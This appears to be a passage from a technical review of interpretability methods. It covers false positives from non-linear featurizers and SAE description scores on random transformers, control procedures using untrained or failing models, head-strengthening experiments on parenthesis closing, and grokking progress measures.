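The proof shows only that a suitable featurizer exists. To test whether training can produce one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as featurizers on IOI in four Pythia models. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 and 70 million had not. The non-linear featurizers matched the algorithm to all four models. They also reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialized models of every size.

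The two small models scored somewhat lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the models' hidden vectors become too similar for the featurizer to extract the information it needs. The score fell even though the models had learned a good deal about language from scratch, so it was not tracking their ability.

Checkpoints of the 410M model show the same problem. The model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including random initialization. Featurizers with one or two layers reached that level only later in training.

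These false positives also occur outside language models. In a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, rotations found the intermediate comparisons much more easily in the early layers than in the last one. Non-linear featurizers found them almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where they are located. In untrained versions of the network, the best of five runs still had an IIA above 80%.

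Sutter and colleagues also tested networks they had trained to use a particular algorithm. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" from three comparisons. A network can compute the two brackets first, or it can compute B and the value of "A or C", then combine those to get the same answer. With rotations, a network trained to use the brackets had an IIA of about 100% for that algorithm and 75% for the other. A network trained to use the other algorithm had an IIA of about 100% for that one and 65% for the brackets. Non-linear featurizers removed almost all of the difference in the first network and all of it in the second.

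This comparison favors rotations because the training placed each variable in its own set of neurons. It still shows that a non-linear featurizer can hide a known difference.

However, IIA stayed near 50% with all three types of featurizer when the hypothesized algorithm simply stored a copy of the first vector. A non-linear featurizer could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples, with an IIA above 99% on them, but not on the full set of 1.28 million. Practical featurizers therefore have limits that the one in the proof lacks, but researchers don't know in advance what those limits are.

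### What linear featurizers assume

A rotation replaces the values along the same fixed set of directions for every pair of inputs, so it can't act as a lookup table, and a swap works only if the network has arranged its vectors suitably. In the Pythia-410M experiment, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on IOI but was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation may learn part of the task too.

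The restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions or in flat subspaces. If a network stores a variable in some other form, a rotation can miss it. A researcher who allows more flexible featurizers may find the variable, but may also find variables the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend linear featurizers when there is reason to believe the hypothesis is true of that variable, and offer no general rule for other cases.

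How much the restriction matters depends on how often language models store variables non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there is no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although researchers have found one in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, citing work in which models represent the days of the week on a circle. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane with two directions, so such a feature doesn't necessarily need a non-linear featurizer. The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that non-linear variables are rare, since most searches have used linear methods.

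Linear methods can also be too flexible. *Parasite Features* reports that adding a linear step to a plain rotation made spurious pathways more likely. In one case, the method found a pathway through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender does not affect verb number in English.

Arad and colleagues cite Sutter and colleagues as a reason to be careful with the non-linear featurizer in the 2025 shared task. They compare the risk to an older problem with probes, small networks trained to read a property from hidden vectors. A powerful probe can memorize the property instead of finding it in the vectors. The shared-task method may carry less risk than Sutter and colleagues' featurizers, because its extra network operates only during training. Running the method on an untrained Llama would test this directly.

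### Testing on new names

The perfect scores on IOI depended partly on how Sutter and colleagues divided their data. The training and test sets contained different sentences but the same names. When they used different names in the two sets, even complex featurizers could not match the algorithm to the random version of Pythia-410M. In the trained version, the non-linear featurizer still had a perfect IIA, and the rotation had a fairly high one.

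Testing on new names therefore distinguished the random model from the capable one without restricting the featurizer to linear maps. The result suggests that the featurizer had memorized what to do with particular names in the random model, and had found something more general in the capable one. It doesn't establish whether the capable model uses the hypothesized algorithm. Nor does it show what would happen in the trained 31M and 70M models, which represent names consistently but can't do the task, because the test only compared a capable model with a random one.

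MIB already tests IOI on new names, and other tasks can be tested the same way. For addition, a researcher could hold out individual numbers, not just pairs of numbers, since a featurizer trained on 17 and 25 in separate problems may be able to handle 17 + 25.

### Descriptions of features in random transformers

Random networks can also produce convincing results in methods that use no hypothesis about the algorithm. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers often judge an SAE by having a language model describe each feature, based on the text that activates it, and then checking the description. Heap and colleagues' main check gives a language model text with some tokens marked, and the model uses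 the description to judge whether those tokens activate the feature.

They compared the trained models with four alternatives:

- the model at the start of its training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output matrix left in place;
- the trained model, with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears.

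In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three randomized models overlapped. Only the version with fresh random vectors was near chance. The randomized models were easier to tell apart from the trained ones at small sizes, such as 70 million parameters, so the problem was worse in larger models, where researchers would most want to use the method.

A likely reason is that a random transformer still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, and passes much of that information on. An SAE can then find a feature that responds to the word "dog". Describing that feature as "the word dog" is correct but gives no information about what the network has learned.

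Heap and colleagues found support for this in a different measure, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features represent more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, it was generally lower and did not grow, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs therefore found different things in the two kinds of model, but the average description score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing against a randomized baseline and measuring how abstract the features are.

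### A control that separates trained and random models

Other methods do distinguish the two. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) detect concepts from whether each entry in a hidden vector is positive or negative. They start with a list of 50 words for each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, and look for entries whose sign separates the words on a list from the rest of the vocabulary.

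Suppose an entry is positive for 90% of the animal words and for 20% of all other tokens. Its score is (1 + 0.9 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.85. An entry that is positive equally often in both groups scores 0.5. Nalagatla and colleagues count a concept as detectable if its best entry scores at least 0.75.

| Models | Average score of the best entry | Detectable concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Four trained language models | 0.85 to 0.88 | 168 of 171 in one model, all 175 in the others |
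| Randomly initialized models | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0 to 11 of 175 |

The best entry out of thousands will score above 0.5 by chance, so a baseline is necessary for interpreting the scores. In the trained models, the best entry scored below about 0.65 for 95% of random word lists. The random models' scores for real concepts are therefore close to what random word lists can produce.

This method probably passes the test because the researchers fix the concepts before they look at the model. A random network hasn't been trained to give "dog" and "horse" similar vectors, so its vectors for animal words have nothing in common. An SAE, however, learns its own features, and these can represent single words.

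The control shows that the concepts depend on training, but not that the model's layers compute them. In every trained model, Nalagatla and colleagues could detect at least 163 of the concepts from the embeddings alone, before any layer had run. A model with trained embeddings and random layers, like one in Heap and colleagues' study, would help show what the layers add.

### Running the control

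These studies suggest a procedure for any claim that a method has found a mechanism in a model:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the original and counterfactual prompts.
2. Choose at least one control model that can't do the task. It can be the same model before training, a version with randomized weights, or a trained model that fails.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the control, including any training of featurizers or masks, with the same data and the same amount of tuning.
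4. Test both on names, numbers or templates that did not appear in the training data.
5. Report both scores and the gap between them, over several random seeds.

Suppose one featurizer has an IIA of 95% on the trained model and 90% on the untrained one, and another has 85% and 50%. The second featurizer's result is better evidence that the trained model has the variable, although its IIA on that model is lower.

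The choice of control affects what the gap means. An untrained model shows what the method can produce from the architecture and the data, but its weights may be much larger or smaller than the trained model's, which can affect the result. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones remove this difference. In Heap and colleagues' study, models randomized this way resembled the trained models more closely on several SAE measures than models at the start of training did.

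A trained model that fails at the task is a stricter control. It has learned about words and grammar, so a difference between it and a capable model is more likely to come from the ability to do the task. Earlier checkpoints of the capable model are convenient controls because they share its architecture and training data.

A low score on the control is informative only if the search was thorough. When Sutter and colleagues trained a featurizer on the random 31M model, the featurizer's error stopped falling between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported a large gap between the trained and random models, which disappeared with more training. The two smaller models also needed a higher learning rate and more precise arithmetic. Using the same settings for the control may therefore not be enough if they suit only the trained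 model.

Circuit scores also need adjusting, because a random model's logit difference is usually close to zero on both the original and the counterfactual prompts, which makes the faithfulness ratio unstable. Raw logit differences or the share of changed answers are better for this comparison. Heap and colleagues faced a similar problem with a score that measures how well an SAE preserves a model's predictions, because a random model has no good predictions to preserve.

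### Closing parentheses

A failing model can also contain a working mechanism. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses in code. For example, the line "print(str(str(523" needs three closing parentheses. The models tested have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so each prompt has a one-token answer.

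In tests of seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, all seven always answered correctly when the line needed one or two parentheses, but most did poorly when it needed three or four. The four GPT-2 models never answered correctly when it needed four.

Rai and colleagues then converted each attention head's output directly into scores for the four possible tokens and checked how often the right token scored highest. The table shows how many heads reached at least 70% accuracy for one or more of the four lengths.

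| Model | Total heads | One length | Two lengths | Three lengths | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

One head in CodeLlama was right almost every time for all four lengths, while the full model averaged 96%. Heads that do well at only one length are less impressive, because a head that always favors three parentheses will be right on every line that needs three, even if it ignores the prompt. Only heads that succeed at several lengths must be responding to the line's contents.

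Most components also raised the scores of both right and wrong tokens. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

To test this, they ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the most reliable ones by a constant between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening five heads raised accuracy on lines that need three parentheses from 0% to 100%. With ten heads strengthened, the model was also right almost every time on lines that need four. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% for every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on lines that need four.

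This intervention is much less flexible than a non-linear featurizer. It uses the same heads and the same multiplier on every prompt, so the information about how many parentheses a particular line needs has to come from the model. The researchers also measured accuracy on prompts they had not used to rank the heads or choose the multiplier. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of these models could already count the open parentheses on such lines, although their answers did not show it.

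However, all prompts of a given length come from one template and differ only in a three-digit number. Rai and colleagues note that this may exaggerate the effect. The method did not noticeably harm other coding ability. With 20 heads strengthened, the share of problems solved on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, went from 30.5% to 29.9% in CodeLlama, from 11.6% to 17.1% in Llama 2 and from 10.4% to 11.0% in Pythia.

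The explanation is also incomplete. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium each have one head that is accurate on lines that need four parentheses, and their best heads are similarly reliable. Yet strengthening heads fixed GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 Small, and Rai and colleagues could not find out why.

They also tried strengthening heads from circuits they had found with activation patching. This worked about as well in models with more than a billion parameters, but often failed in smaller ones. Some of the circuit heads pass information between earlier positions in the prompt and don't affect the output directly, and strengthening them can lower accuracy even though they matter to the computation. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening five such heads along with the ten best ones lowered accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

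The circuits may also have been weaker because the model failed on these lines, so patching had no successful output to break or restore. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the circuit heads did help GPT-2 XL, which also started at 0%.

On arithmetic, strengthening heads had mixed results. Pythia-6.9B improved from 14% to 35% on multiplication and from 25% to 32% on addition, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. Restoring an ability with a simple intervention is good evidence that the model had the parts for it. Failing to restore it doesn't show that the parts are missing, since GPT-2 XL, for example, may have a mechanism for addition that strengthening heads can't bring out.

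### Mechanisms that form before accuracy rises

A mechanism can also develop during training before the model visibly succeeds. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply, which researchers call grokking.

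"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" first works out how the fully trained network adds. The network represents the numbers as waves with a few particular frequencies and combines them using trigonometric identities. The paper then measures the role of those frequencies at earlier checkpoints in two ways. It removes them to see how much worse the network does on its training examples, and it removes everything else to see how well the network does on new examples.

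Both measures changed before accuracy on new examples rose. The network had been building the general mechanism gradually while memorized answers still dominated its output. Accuracy jumped when training removed most of the memorization. As in the parentheses example, the network contained a sound mechanism while something else determined its answers.

This is a strong case for studying a model before it can do a task, but the researchers knew what to look for because they had first explained a network that could do it. The checkpoints also served as controls, since the measures showed little sign of the mechanism in the earliest phase, when the network was only memorizing.

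Without such controls, an apparent early mechanism can be an artifact of the analysis. A researcher using the eight-layer featurizer could have concluded that Pythia-410M had the IOI algorithm thousands of steps before it could do the task. But the featurizer also found the algorithm at step 0, before any training, so it would have found the algorithm whether or not the model was developing it.

### Reliable errors and missing abilities

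A model that fails a task may fail consistently. Suppose a model closes "print(str(str(523" with two parentheses instead of three in 98% of such lines, and the token for two parentheses leads the token for three by 2 logits on average. A researcher can look for the causes of this error. The logit difference should then compare the model's wrong answer with the right one, and the counterfactual should be a similar line that the model closes correctly. If patching a component removes the error, that component was helping to produce it.

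Another model might divide its answers evenly among the four tokens. It would also fail most of the time, but it would have no consistent error to explain. The smaller Chinchilla models were like this when they chose among the letters A to D.

To show that an error is systematic, researchers need to find it on new prompts, because even a model that guesses will repeat some mistakes in any fixed set of questions. They can strengthen the case by predicting when the error will become more common. Wang and colleagues predicted that an extra mention of Mary would make GPT-2 Small fail more often on IOI, and it did. CMD suits such studies better than CPR because circuits score better on CMD when they include the components responsible for the error.

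Rai and colleagues' study lies between these cases. The GPT-2 models always failed on lines that need four parentheses. But the analysis measures support for the right token, so it better explains how the models miss that token than why they output a particular wrong one.

| Claim | Behavioral evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model does the task with this mechanism | Accuracy well above chance on the original and counterfactual prompts |
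| This mechanism causes an error | The same kind of wrong answer on new prompts, and similar prompts on which the error disappears |
| The model has a working mechanism for a task it fails | High accuracy on new prompts after a simple intervention that can't supply the answer |
| The mechanism forms before the ability appears | A later checkpoint that does the task, and earlier ones in which the same measure finds nothing |
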